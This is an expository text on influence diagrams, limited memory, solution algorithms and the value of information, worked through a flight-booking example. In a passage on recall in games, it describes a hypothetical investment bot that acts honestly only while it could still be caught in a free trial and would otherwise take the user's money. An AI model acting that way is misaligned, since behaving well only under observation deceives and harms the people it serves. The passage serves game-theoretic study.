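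The diagrams' inventors, Howard and Matheson (2005), apply a different standard in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, where they call the diagrams ubiquitous and emphasise that a single picture replaced awkward manipulations of trees. Their view is compatible with Pearl's complaint, because a picture can help people discuss a decision before anyone has worked out how to compute with it. Research on solving the diagrams directly began with Olmsted in 1983 and Shachter in 1986, about a decade after the notation appeared, which also supports Pearl.

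### Perfect recall

Analysts traditionally assume that the agent in an influence diagram makes its decisions in a fixed order and has perfect recall. Each earlier decision and all its parents are therefore also parents of every later decision. Analysts often leave these extra arrows out of the drawing to reduce clutter, which can make a problem look much simpler than it is.

*Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) introduced limited-memory influence diagrams, which drop both assumptions. In these diagrams, the agent knows only what the drawn arrows show. The paper's example is a farmer who raises a pig for four months and then sells it, for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it has a certain disease. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig and may give it an injection that costs 100 kroner. The test is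 positive for 80 percent of sick pigs and 10 percent of healthy ones.

A farmer with perfect recall knows every earlier test and injection, so the third decision has five yes-or-no parents and 2³² policies. The three decisions together have 2⁴² strategies, or about 4.4 trillion. A farmer who keeps no records knows only the current test result and the pig's age, which leaves four policies for each decision and 64 strategies. The best strategies earn almost the same amount:

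| Strategy | Expected earnings (kroner) |
|---|---|
| Always inject | 586 |
| Never inject | 669 |
| Inject after every positive test | 718 |
| Best without records (no injection in month 1, then inject after a positive test) | 727 |
| Best with perfect recall | 729 |

Keeping records is worth only 2 kroner here, but forgetting can do much more harm in other cases. A doctor who forgot that a patient was allergic to a drug might prescribe it again. A designer can prevent this by adding a node for the important fact and an arrow from it to each later decision. The designer can also start from perfect recall and remove arrows. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2013; first published in 2000) shows how to identify remembered information that the agent can ignore without loss.

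Khaled (2013), in *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search*, describes limited memory as a trade-off between the quality of a strategy and the difficulty of finding it. But having fewer strategies doesn't always make the best one easier to find. An agent with perfect recall can settle its last decision first, because it will remember what it did earlier. A forgetful agent has to infer this from its own strategy. If the farmer treats every pig that tests positive in the second month, a positive test in the third may mean something different than if he treats none, so the best policy for one month can depend on the policy for another. (In the pig example it happens not to matter, because injecting after a positive test is always best in the third month.)

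Mauá and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete even for very simple graphs whose variables have at most three values. Their proof uses a game in which players in separate rooms each add a ball to an urn or remove one, and all win if the urn ends up empty. A limited-memory diagram can also represent a team whose members, like these players, share a goal but can't tell one another what they have seen.

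### Decisions that repeat

Many problems repeat the same pattern at every step, as the pig diagram does every month. In a Markov decision process, each step has a state, an action and a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the agent sees the state before acting, perfect recall does not help, because the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future.

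The farmer sees only the test result, never whether the pig is healthy. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which earlier observations remain useful because each gives evidence about the hidden state. By the third month there are 32 possible histories of test results and injections to plan for, and by the twelfth there would be more than eight million. A limited-memory diagram lets the designer decide how much of the history the agent keeps. If it keeps only the latest test result, there are two cases to plan for in any month.

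### Several agents

The simplest way to include another agent is to represent its choice as a chance node. In Shachter's example, a patient choosing a treatment would draw the choice as a decision node, but a clinic considering whether to offer a screening test would draw the patient's choice as a chance node. This works if the clinic can estimate what patients will do. It is less suitable when each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

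Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams assign every decision and utility node to a particular agent. In their main example, Alice wants to build a patio with an ocean view, but a tree in Bob's yard blocks it. She can poison the tree. Bob can't tell whether she has, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick and can pay for a tree doctor. Before Alice decides about the patio, she sees whether the doctor came.

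The usual solution to such a problem is a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent has a strategy and none could do better by changing only its own. The graph shows which decisions an agent must predict to find an equilibrium. Alice can't judge whether poisoning is worthwhile without knowing when Bob would call the doctor. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's strategy, because he sees the tree's condition and the poison affects the tree's survival only through that condition.

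An agent that sees another agent's action may also need to know the strategy behind it. In a card game where one player looks at a card and bets, the other sees the bet but must know the first player's strategy to infer anything about the card.

Multi-agent diagrams can be far smaller than game trees. In another of Koller and Milch's examples, landowners along a new road decide in turn what to build, and each sees only the nearest plots to the north. If each plot has three possible buildings and three possible values for its owner's private information, the game tree for four plots has 6,561 endpoints, and each additional plot multiplies that number by nine. The diagram gains only a few nodes per plot. Using this structure, Koller and Milch solved the game for 34 plots in an hour and 21 minutes.

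A game may have many equilibria, some less reasonable than others. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) therefore applies stricter solution concepts from game theory to these diagrams. The diagrams contain one structure and one set of probabilities for everyone, so in general they can't describe agents with different beliefs about the game they are playing, as Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward note in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*.

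### Reading the arrows as causes

The arrows between chance nodes don't have to run from causes to effects. Shachter compares two networks for a gas tank, its gauge and a mission that requires a full tank. In one, an arrow runs from the tank to the gauge, and in the other, from the gauge to the tank. Both can represent the same probabilities, so you can use either to work out what a low reading implies about the tank. But if the arrows stand for causes, the second network implies that someone could fill the tank by moving the gauge's needle.

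An ordinary influence diagram makes causal claims only about the agent's decisions, which can affect only the nodes downstream of them. In the causal influence diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, every arrow represents a cause. One example is a program that recommends how many calories a user should eat. Physical activity affects both the user's fitness and the step count on a fitness tracker, but the program sees only the step count. If the user shakes the tracker, the diagram correctly implies that the step count and the recommendation may change while physical activity stays the same. Everitt and colleagues use such diagrams to work out what an AI system could gain by influencing. For example, they examine whether a question-answering system has an incentive to change the world with its answers instead of just predicting events.

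The flight diagram is not causal, because a disruption can't cause an earlier forecast. Suppose the airline starts keeping a spare plane at the connection, which prevents all disruptions. If the arrow from disruption to forecast meant causation, the forecast should predict no disruption 80 percent of the time, up from 50. But the forecasters don't know about the plane and will predict disruptions as often as before. A causal diagram would include the storms that lead to both the disruptions and the forecasts. It would correctly imply that the forecasts stay the same but no longer give the program a reason to buy the direct ticket. The designer needs some knowledge of airlines and weather to draw this diagram, because past records of forecasts and disruptions fit an arrow in either direction equally well.

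## How is the best strategy computed from an influence diagram?

With a forecast, there are only four strategies for buying the ticket, so a program could calculate the expected utility of each and pick the best. Larger problems have far too many strategies for that, so the standard method works backwards from the last decision. For each set of observations the agent may have made by then, the program averages the utility of each option over what is still unknown and keeps the best option. It then averages over those observations and repeats the process for the previous decision.

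For the flight with a forecast, the whole calculation is

Σ(forecast) max(ticket) Σ(disruption) P(forecast, disruption) × u(ticket, disruption),

where the program works from right to left. Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer (2013; first published in 1994), in *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees*, derive the same pattern for any number of decisions, provided that they come in a fixed order and the agent has perfect recall. Sums over what the agent observes alternate with maxima over what it chooses, and the innermost sum covers whatever it never observes.

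Swapping two neighbouring sums doesn't change the result, but swapping a sum and a maximum can. In the flight example without a forecast, averaging first gives 0.7 for the direct flight and 0.6 for the connecting one, so the maximum is 0.7. Maximising first gives 1 if there is no disruption and 0.7 if there is one, which averages 0.85. Only an agent that knew about the disruption before booking could achieve 0.85. Maximising too early never lowers the result, and a program with this bug overestimates its expected utility whenever the missing information would have changed its choice.

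### Shachter's algorithm

Analysts originally had to unfold a diagram into a decision tree to solve it. In 1986 Shachter published an algorithm that works on the diagram directly, removing one node after another until only a single utility is left. Shachter describes four main operations:

| Operation | When the program can use it | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a node | A decision or an unobserved chance node has no children | Deletes it, because it can't affect utility |
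| Average out a chance node | Its only child is a utility node | Replaces the utilities with their averages, which now depend on the chance node's parents |
| Maximise out a decision | Its only child is a utility node, and the agent knows all the other parents of that node | Records the best option in each case and keeps its utility |
| Reverse an arrow | It joins two chance nodes, and no other directed path leads from the first to the second | Calculates new probabilities by Bayes' rule and gives each node the other's parents |

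If there are several utility nodes, the program also has to add them together. Shachter advises doing this as late as possible, because separate utility nodes have smaller tables.

In the flight example, the program first reverses the arrow from disruption to forecast. It can't start with the ticket, because utility also depends on the disruption, which is unknown at booking, and it can't average out the disruption yet, because the forecast is also a child of that node. After the reversal, each forecast has a probability of 0.5, as in the decision tree, and a disruption has a probability of 0.2 after a good forecast and 0.8 after a bad one.

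The disruption now has only one child, so the program averages it out. After a good forecast, for example, the connecting flight is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84.

| Forecast | Connecting flight | Direct flight | Best ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 0.84 | 0.70 | Connecting |
| Disruption | 0.36 | 0.70 | Direct |

Utility now depends only on the ticket and the forecast. The program has the forecast when it books, so it can maximise out the ticket and record the last column as its strategy. This leaves a utility of 0.84 after a good forecast and 0.70 after a bad one. Averaging out the forecast gives the strategy's expected utility, 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.77. In the more detailed diagram, with separate nodes for cost and punctuality, the program would average out those two nodes first and then take the same steps.

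It often helps to simplify a diagram before solving it. For example, a second forecast that arrives only after the booking is made has no children, so the program can drop it. The program can also drop some information arcs. Mauá and colleagues describe a version of their urn game in which each player sees how many balls are in the urn and what the previous player did. Once a player knows the number of balls, the previous player's move makes no difference, so the arc from that move can be removed. Shachter's fast Bayes-Ball test finds such arcs from the graph alone.

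Reversing an arrow usually takes the most computation, because the tables grow when nodes inherit each other's parents. In one of Shachter's examples, risk behaviour affects whether someone has HIV, and a test result depends on the infection and the type of test. If each variable has two values, the infection table has two rows and the result table has four. After the arrow from infection to result is reversed, the result depends on risk behaviour and the type of test, so its table still has four rows. Infection now depends on both of those and on the result, so its table grows to eight rows.

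### Variable elimination and junction trees

Variable elimination doesn't use arc reversals. To eliminate a variable, the program multiplies all the tables that contain it, then sums over its values, or takes the maximum over them if the variable is a decision. This produces a new table over the other variables in those tables.

In the flight example, eliminating the disruption gives a table for forecast and ticket. After a good forecast, the entries are 0.42 for the connecting flight and 0.35 for the direct one. After a bad forecast, they are 0.18 and 0.35. Each entry is the earlier utility multiplied by the probability of the forecast, so the program doesn't have to divide by that probability and multiply by it again later. Adding the larger entry for each forecast gives 0.42 + 0.35 = 0.77. Several utility nodes complicate the bookkeeping because probabilities multiply and utilities add,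 so Jensen and colleagues keep the two in separate tables.

The time and memory needed depend mainly on the largest group of variables that the program must handle together, because a table for n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ entries. The size of that group depends on the order in which the program eliminates variables. Suppose a storm may delay flights at each of 20 airports. To find the chance of a delay at one of them, the program can eliminate the other 19 delays one at a time and never handle more than two variables together. If it eliminated the storm first, it would get a table for all 20 delays, with more than a million entries.

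A program that has to make a decision may not be free to choose the order of the sums. If it sees all 20 delays before booking but never sees the storm itself, it must sum over the storm, then choose a ticket, then sum over the delays. The big table is unavoidable unless the problem has further structure. For instance, if the storm affects all the airports equally, only the number of delays matters, and 21 cases are enough.

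Jensen and colleagues organise the computation with a strong junction tree. To build it, the program draws a line between any two variables that appear in the same table and removes the directions of the arrows. It then eliminates the variables one at a time, in an order that respects the alternation of sums and maxima, and connects all the remaining neighbours of each variable it eliminates. The groups of variables that end up fully connected become the nodes of a tree, arranged so that if two groups share a variable, every group on the path between them contains it too. At each group, the program eliminates the variables that the group doesn't share with its neighbour nearer the root, and passes a table for the rest to that neighbour. "Strong" means that this order never puts a maximum before a sum that should come first.

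Their example has four decisions and twelve chance variables, but its largest group has only five variables. If every variable had two values, the largest table would have 32 entries, compared with 65,536 for a table of all sixteen variables. Finding the best order of elimination is NP-hard, so programs use rules of thumb.

### What memory costs

Perfect recall makes it possible to work backwards, but it also makes the policy longer. An agent that remembers k yes-or-no observations needs a policy with 2ᵏ rows, one for each combination of observations. Ten observations give 1,024 rows, which is manageable because the program can find the best option for each row separately. For a decision with two options, this avoids comparing all 2¹⁰²⁴ policies. Thirty observations give more than a billion rows, so even writing down the policy is a problem.

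*The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2012) describes two ways around this. The designer can let the agent observe something that makes its earlier history irrelevant, such as the number of balls in the urn game, but often no such observation is available. Otherwise, the designer can limit the agent's memory. This keeps each policy short, but the policies can then depend on one another, so the program can no longer simply work backwards.

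For such diagrams, Lauritzen and Nilsson proposed a method called single policy updating. The program starts with any strategy. It holds every policy fixed except one, which turns the other decisions into ordinary chance nodes, and finds the best policy for the remaining decision. It then does the same for the other decisions in turn, and continues until changing any single policy would not raise expected utility. Expected utility never falls, so the process ends, but the final strategy may not be the best one.

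Suppose two programs book the outbound and return flights without communicating, for a traveller who wants the same airline both ways. Flying with airline A both ways has a utility of 9, flying with B both ways has 8, and the two mixed trips have 1 and 2. If the initial strategy is B both ways, changing either booking by itself lowers the utility to 2 or less, so the method stops at this local optimum and misses the better strategy of A both ways. Running the method from several initial strategies makes it less likely to miss the best one, but doesn't guarantee finding it.

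Single policy updating is guaranteed to find the best strategy for some diagrams, which Parmentier, Cohen and colleagues (2019) call soluble in *Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams*. Roughly, a diagram is soluble if a program can settle its decisions in some order without knowing the policies for those it has yet to settle. Mauá and colleagues note that perfect recall and a fixed order of decisions are enough to make a diagram soluble. The lack of a guarantee for other diagrams matters in practice because, according to Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), single policy updating is the default in Hugin, a well-known program for solving influence diagrams.

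### How hard is the general problem?

Treewidth measures how tangled a graph is. It is one less than the size of the largest group of variables that a program must handle together when it processes them in the best order. If the treewidth is small, a program can quickly calculate the expected utility of a given strategy, but finding the best strategy may still be hard. The limited-memory problem that Mauá and colleagues proved NP-complete has a treewidth of two and at most three values per variable. The difficulty comes from the number of strategies, not from the probabilities. Having several utility nodes doesn't cause it either, since their 2012 paper shows how to merge them into one while adding at most three to the treewidth.

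Even a strategy that is good but not optimal can be hard to find. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and variables may have any number of values. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a fraction 1/2ᶿ of the best expected utility, where θ is the number of probabilities and utilities in the diagram. With 20 such numbers, that fraction is less than one in a million. This is a worst-case result, and a particular diagram may be much easier.

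If both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are limited, a program can find a strategy whose expected utility is within a factor of 1 + ε of the best possible, for any ε above zero. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the diagram and with 1/ε.

The method builds strategies piece by piece. It discards a partial strategy if another is at least as good in every situation that the rest of the diagram could produce. It also discards one of any two partial strategies whose numbers all lie within a factor of 1 + ε/(2m) of each other, where m is the number of steps in the calculation. These errors multiply, but after m steps the total factor is at most 1 + ε. To limit the total error to 1 percent over 50 steps, the method uses a factor of 1.0001 at each step.

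The exact version of the algorithm discards only partial strategies that are no better than another in any situation. In tests on 1,620 random diagrams, it solved about 96 percent within 12 hours each, including some with 10⁶⁴ strategies. An earlier algorithm solved 68 percent, and none with more than 10²⁵ strategies. The approximate version was usually slower than the exact one, even with an allowed error of 10 percent, because looking for near-duplicates took more time than it saved. The approximation result is therefore more useful for showing where the difficulty lies than for solving diagrams of this kind.

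### Integer programming

Most recent methods translate the diagram into a mixed-integer linear program, a problem of maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Companies have spent decades improving general software for such problems, and a diagram's author can use it instead of writing a new algorithm.

A strategy is easy to express in this form. For each row of a policy and each option, there is a variable that equals 1 if the agent takes that option and 0 if not, and the variables in each row must add up to 1. Expected utility is harder to express, because it involves products of these variables when there are several decisions. Researchers have found three main ways to make it linear:

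- Decision Programming adds a variable for every complete path, meaning every combination of values for all the chance and decision nodes. The variable can be 1 only if the strategy agrees with the path at each decision.
- Parmentier and colleagues use a version of the junction tree and add a variable for the probability of each combination of values within a group. Groups that overlap must agree about the variables they share. If the diagram is soluble, the program can ignore the whole-number requirement and still find the best strategy, which makes the problem much easier.
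- Terho and colleagues start from complete paths but merge those that differ only in things the agent never observes, since no strategy can treat them differently.

The flight example has eight complete paths, because the disruption, the forecast and the ticket each have two values. Merging the paths that differ only in the disruption leaves four. Their contributions to expected utility are 0.42, 0.35, 0.18 and 0.35, the same numbers that came from eliminating the disruption. The solver then picks one ticket for each forecast.

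Terho and colleagues compared the three approaches on 50 randomly generated versions of each problem, with a limit of one hour and 16 gigabytes of memory. One problem is about inspecting and maintaining a turbine. It has nine chance nodes, of which the agent observes five, and two decisions with three options each. Another is about an oil prospector who chooses which geological tests to run and then whether to drill. In the third, the managers of a lake decide how closely to monitor the water and how much clean water to add. These are the average times with the solver's standard settings:

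| Problem | Merged paths | Junction tree | Complete paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine, 3 values per chance node | 2.6 seconds | 42 seconds | None solved |
| Turbine, 6 values per chance node | 1,111 seconds | None solved | None solved |
| Oil, 6 tests | 10 seconds | 804 seconds | 1,878 seconds |
| Oil, 7 tests | 107 seconds | None solved | None solved |
| Lake, 9 values per continuous quantity | 1.1 seconds | 3,080 seconds (37 of 50 solved) | None solved |

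Merging helps most when the agent observes only a few of many chance nodes. With six values per chance node, merging reduces the turbine problem from about 90 million complete paths to about 70,000. The number of merged paths still grows exponentially with the number of decisions and observed variables, and all three methods failed on the oil problem with eight tests. The junction tree does better on problems that repeat the same pattern at every step, like the pig farm, and on a version of the oil problem in which the prospector sees each result before choosing the next test. Terho and colleagues conclude that no formulation is best for every problem.

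These comparisons also leave out the older methods, which would do well on the oil problem. The prospector knows which tests were run and what they showed, so a program can work backwards. If "not run" counts as a result, eight tests have 65,536 possible combinations, which an ordinary computer can go through quickly. The stronger reason to use integer programming is that it can handle limited memory and goals other than expected utility.

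One such goal is conditional value-at-risk, the average utility in the worst cases, for example the worst 20 percent. The lake problem uses this measure. With the forecast, the traveller's best strategy gives a utility of 0.2 with probability 0.1, 0.7 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.4. Half of the worst 20 percent has utility 0.2 and half has 0.7, so the average is 0.45. The direct ticket always gives 0.7, so a program with this goal would buy it whatever the forecast.

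Working backwards is generally unsuitable when the goal depends on the worst 20 percent of results, because whether a result belongs to that group depends on what the strategy does after other observations. An integer program can include variables that identify the worst cases for each candidate strategy. Because of this dependence, an agent with this goal may also need information that an agent maximising expected utility could safely ignore, so a designer who changes the goal should restore any information arcs removed earlier.

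Limits on probabilities are simpler to add. The program sums the probabilities of all the paths where the traveller is late and keeps the total within a chosen limit. The best strategy with the forecast makes the traveller late 10 percent of the time, so a limit of 5 percent would again make the program choose the direct ticket. With a limit of zero, the same kind of constraint can enforce a budget or a rule such as never using equipment that nobody has bought.

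However, an agent with either kind of goal can violate the independence axiom. Applying conditional value-at-risk to the traveller's measured utilities would also count their dislike of risk twice. It makes more sense to apply it to quantities such as money or hours of delay, or to use a limit from outside the traveller's preferences, such as an employer's rule about late arrivals.

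## How much is information worth before a decision?

With a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time, the booking program's best strategy has an expected utility of 0.77. Without the forecast, its best choice is the direct ticket, with a utility of 0.70. The difference, 0.07, is the forecast's value of information, which is the gain in expected utility from observing something before deciding, not counting the cost of the observation. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the theory in a 1961 book, and later authors usually take the definition from a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard.

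### Perfect foresight and imperfect signals

Let P(s) be the probability of state s, and u(a, s) the utility of taking action a in that state. An agent that learns the state before acting can choose the best action for each state, so the value of perfect information is

Σ(s) P(s) max(a) u(a, s) − max(a) Σ(s) P(s) u(a, s).

For the flight, this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.15. Perfect foresight changes the program's choice only when there is no disruption, which happens half the time. The program then gains 0.3 by buying the connecting ticket.

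A signal e, such as a forecast, usually leaves some doubt about the state. The agent chooses the best action for each signal it might receive, and the value of the signal is

Σ(e) P(e) max(a) Σ(s) P(s | e) u(a, s) − max(a) Σ(s) P(s) u(a, s).

A forecast that is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing by this formula. When it predicts no disruption, the probability of a disruption falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the connecting flight is worth 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68. That is still less than the direct flight's 0.70, so the program buys the direct ticket whatever the forecast is.

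A forecast with accuracy q predicts no disruption half the time. When it does, the connecting flight is worth 1 − 0.8(1 − q), which is more than the other ticket's 0.7 only if q is above 0.625. Above that accuracy, the forecast's value is half the difference between the two tickets' values, or 0.4q − 0.25.

| Accuracy | Connecting flight after a good forecast | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
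| 60% | 0.68 | 0 |
| 62.5% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.15 |

A forecast that was right only 20 percent of the time would also be worth 0.07, because the program could act on the opposite prediction.

No signal about the state can be worth more than perfect information. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* applies this limit to planners deciding how much to spend on a survey. If a limit of 0.15 is too low to justify looking for forecasts, the program doesn't need to evaluate any of them.

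The value of information also depends on what the agent already believes. If the probability of a disruption is d, perfect foresight is worth 0.3(1 − d) when d is above 0.375 and 0.5d when it is below. The maximum is about 0.19, at d = 0.375, where the two tickets are equally good. Foresight is worth less at d = 0.5, even though the agent is more uncertain about the disruption there, because it is less uncertain about which ticket to buy.

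### Why free information can't hurt a lone agent

The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets it out in formulas. Since P(e)P(s | e) is the probability of getting both e and s, define

g(a, e) = Σ(s) P(s and e) u(a, s).

The expected utility of deciding after the signal is Σ(e) max(a) g(a, e). The expected utility of deciding without it is max(a) Σ(e) g(a, e), because summing over the signals gives back the original probabilities of the states. For any fixed action b and any signal e, g(b, e) is at most max(a) g(a, e), so summing over the signals shows that no fixed action can do better than choosing after the signal. The two expected utilities are equal only if one action is best after every signal that could occur.

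For the 80 percent forecast, the entries of g are:

| Ticket | Forecast of no disruption | Forecast of a disruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Direct | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Better of the two | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |

Good was not the first to prove this. Savage had a version in 1954, and Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey sketched one in two unpublished pages in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

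Ramsey's argument uses a graph of the best ticket's expected utility against the probability of a disruption. The line falls from 1 to 0.7 as the probability rises to 0.375, then stays flat, so its slope never decreases. On such a line, the average height at two points can't be below the height midway between them. A forecast replaces the program's probability of 0.5 with either 0.2 or 0.8, which average 0.5. The average height at those two points is 0.77, compared with 0.70 at the midpoint. With the 60 percent forecast, the new probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, are both on the flat part, so the average stays at 0.70.

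This argument also holds when evidence only makes something more probable, as a glimpse in poor light might. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to such cases. Skyrms shows that the agent only needs to trust its future beliefs. Its present probability for something, given that its later probability will be 0.8, must also be 0.8. Ulysses did not trust his future beliefs. He expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were safe, so he was right to arrange not to act on what he heard.

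In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell studied when one signal is at least as useful as another in every decision. If the program reverses the 80 percent forecast at random one time in three, the result is right 60 percent of the time. A program with the 80 percent forecast can therefore always imitate one with a 60 percent forecast, so the 80 percent forecast is worth at least as much in every decision about disruptions. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one signal is at least as good as another in every decision, adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Some pairs of signals can't be ranked without knowing the decision.

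Good's proof also assumes that observing something has no effect besides providing information. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. Similarly, the program may lose the last direct seat while it waits for a forecast. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" when stated without such conditions.

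### Agents that would rather not know

Under some theories of choice, an agent should refuse free information even when observing it has no side effects. For example, the Allais chooser from the earlier money pump prefers a sure million (option A) to option B, but would choose B if it learned that its ticket was among the first eleven. It would therefore rather choose A without knowing whether its ticket is one of them.

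*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem also fails for several plausible theories of choice with imprecise beliefs, and emphasises that the result depends on how an agent handles a series of decisions. Suppose the program judges each ticket by its lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities, and knows that the probability of a disruption is exactly 0.3. The connecting flight is then worth 0.76, so the program would buy it. A stranger then offers a free prediction, but the program has no idea how accurate it is. It may always be right or always be wrong. After hearing either prediction, the program's probabilities for a disruption range from 0 to 1, so the connecting flight's lowest expected utility is 0.2 and the program buys the direct ticket for 0.7. The program would do better if it didn't listen, or if it could plan to ignore the prediction and keep to that plan,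 but keeping to the plan would mean acting against its later preference.

Evidential decision theory can also recommend ignorance. It judges an action by the results an agent should expect after learning that it had taken the action, even if the action doesn't cause them. In Newcomb's problem, one box visibly contains $1,000 and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. The player may take only the closed box or both boxes. An experimenter put the $1 million in the closed box only if they predicted that the player would take that box alone. If the predictions are right 90 percent of the time, evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, for an expected $900,000.

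Skyrms adds the option of looking inside the closed box before choosing, and assumes the predictions are just as accurate for players who look. An evidential agent knows that it would take both boxes whatever it saw, so looking is evidence that the closed box is empty. The expected payoff from looking is only $101,000, and the agent refuses to look. Causal decision theory considers only what an action can bring about. It recommends taking both boxes whether or not the agent looks, and Skyrms proves that Good's theorem holds for it. An evidential decision theorist can reply that players who refuse to look and take one box usually leave much richer, so the example won't persuade anyone who already accepts one-boxing.

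### When others know what you know

Information can harm an ordinary expected-utility maximiser if other agents change their behaviour because it has that information. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) uses the standard example of two firms that make the same product. Suppose production is free and the price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units. If both firms choose their output at the same time, each makes 40 units and earns $1,600. If the second firm sees the first one's output before choosing its own, the first firm makes 60 units, knowing that the second will then do best to make only 30. The first firm earns $1,800 and the second only $900. The second firm would have lost nothing by learning the first one's output in secret.

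Better memory can also leave both sides worse off. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who is considering an investment bot called Bobble that gets access to her money only after a free trial. A forgetful Bobble can't tell whether the trial is over, so it behaves honestly because it could still be caught. Alice can therefore trust it, and both profit. If Bobble remembers the trial, it will behave honestly until the trial ends and then take the money. Alice expects this, so she doesn't use the bot.

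Even free information can harm the person who is given it. In *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026), a prosecutor buys evidence to persuade a judge, and the seller gives some evidence away to make the rest more valuable. The prosecutor can't ignore the free evidence, because the seller can show it directly to the judge. Before any further purchase, the gift can lower the prosecutor's expected utility by nearly 0.4 and earn the seller slightly less than that. More generally, such free information can't benefit both buyer and seller. A sender can also have a reason to withhold information. In an example from *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), fully informing the receiver lowers the sender's expected utility from about 0.71 to 0, because the receiver then chooses an action the sender dislikes.

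*'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) shows that extra information for one player may help both players, only that player, only the other player, or neither. Zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, are an exception under certain conditions. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which information benefits everyone. Having the forecast won't hurt the booking program as long as the program's choices are too minor for anyone to respond to. But if the airline knows that many customers use the forecast, it may raise the direct fare whenever the forecast is bad.

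### From a gain in utility to a price

A gain of 0.07 in utility still has to be converted into a price. The most an agent should pay for information is the amount at which buying it and then deciding has the same expected utility as deciding without it. This maximum price depends on the agent's attitude to risk, and risk aversion can raise or lower it.

Suppose someone can choose between a sure amount and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, and can first pay to learn how the gamble would turn out. Compare a person who cares only about expected money with one who has exponential utility and a risk tolerance of $1,000:

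| Sure amount | Price for the risk-neutral person | Price for the risk-averse person |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | $200 | $256 |
| $600 | $200 | $180 |

When the sure amount is $400, the risk-neutral person would otherwise gamble, so the information saves them $400 half the time. The risk-averse person would otherwise take the $400, so the information gains them an extra $600 half the time. That gain averages $300, but it is worth only $256 to them because it is uncertain. When the sure amount is $600, both people would otherwise take it, so the information gains each of them $400 half the time. The risk-averse person would pay less for it because they don't know in advance whether it will help.

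For exponential utility, the price of the information is the certainty equivalent with it minus the certainty equivalent without it. Shachter (1999), in *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, notes that this difference is in general only an approximation. If someone with logarithmic utility and $1,000 of other wealth is offered a sure $400 or the gamble, the difference is $259, but the correct price is $254 because paying makes the person poorer and therefore more averse to the remaining risk.

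Converting the forecast's value into dollars requires the traveller's utility for fares between "cheap" and "expensive". Suppose the direct ticket costs $200 more and utility falls in proportion to the extra money spent, even slightly above the expensive fare. Spending $200 then lowers the traveller's utility by 0.3 if they arrive on time and by 0.2 if they are late. With the forecast, they arrive on time 90 percent of the time, so spending an extra $200 would lower their utility by 0.29 on average. The forecast's value of 0.07 is therefore equivalent to about $48.

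### What a wrong utility form costs

Suppose the program ignores the traveller's bonus for a ticket that is both cheap and on time, and simply adds the utilities for cost and punctuality with weights of 2/9 and 7/9. It still buys the direct ticket if it has no forecast and follows the 80 percent forecast if it has one, so an evaluation based only on these bookings would not reveal the error.

But the program now undervalues the forecast:

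| | Correct utilities | Additive utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice without a forecast | 0.700 | 0.778 |
| Best strategy with the 80% forecast | 0.770 | 0.811 |
| Value of the 80% forecast | 0.070 | 0.033 |
| Value of perfect foresight | 0.150 | 0.111 |
| Break-even accuracy | 62.5% | 71.4% |

If the forecast costs 0.05, the program should buy it for a net gain of 0.02, but with the additive form it declines. Measuring the mistake in money avoids comparing numbers on two different utility scales. The additive program would pay at most $30 for the forecast, when it should be willing to pay up to $48. It would also assign no value to a forecast that is right 70 percent of the time, which is worth 0.03.

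The error arises because the additive form puts the direct ticket's utility too close to that of the best outcome. Perfect foresight improves on that ticket by 0.3 when there is no disruption, but the improvement is only 0.22 under the additive form. For someone whose attributes are substitutes, the additive form can instead overstate the value of perfect foresight. With constants of 0.4 for cost and 0.8 for punctuality, perfect foresight is worth 0.10, but rescaling the constants to sum to 1 raises the figure to 0.17, so the program would pay too much for it.

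### What the graph alone reveals

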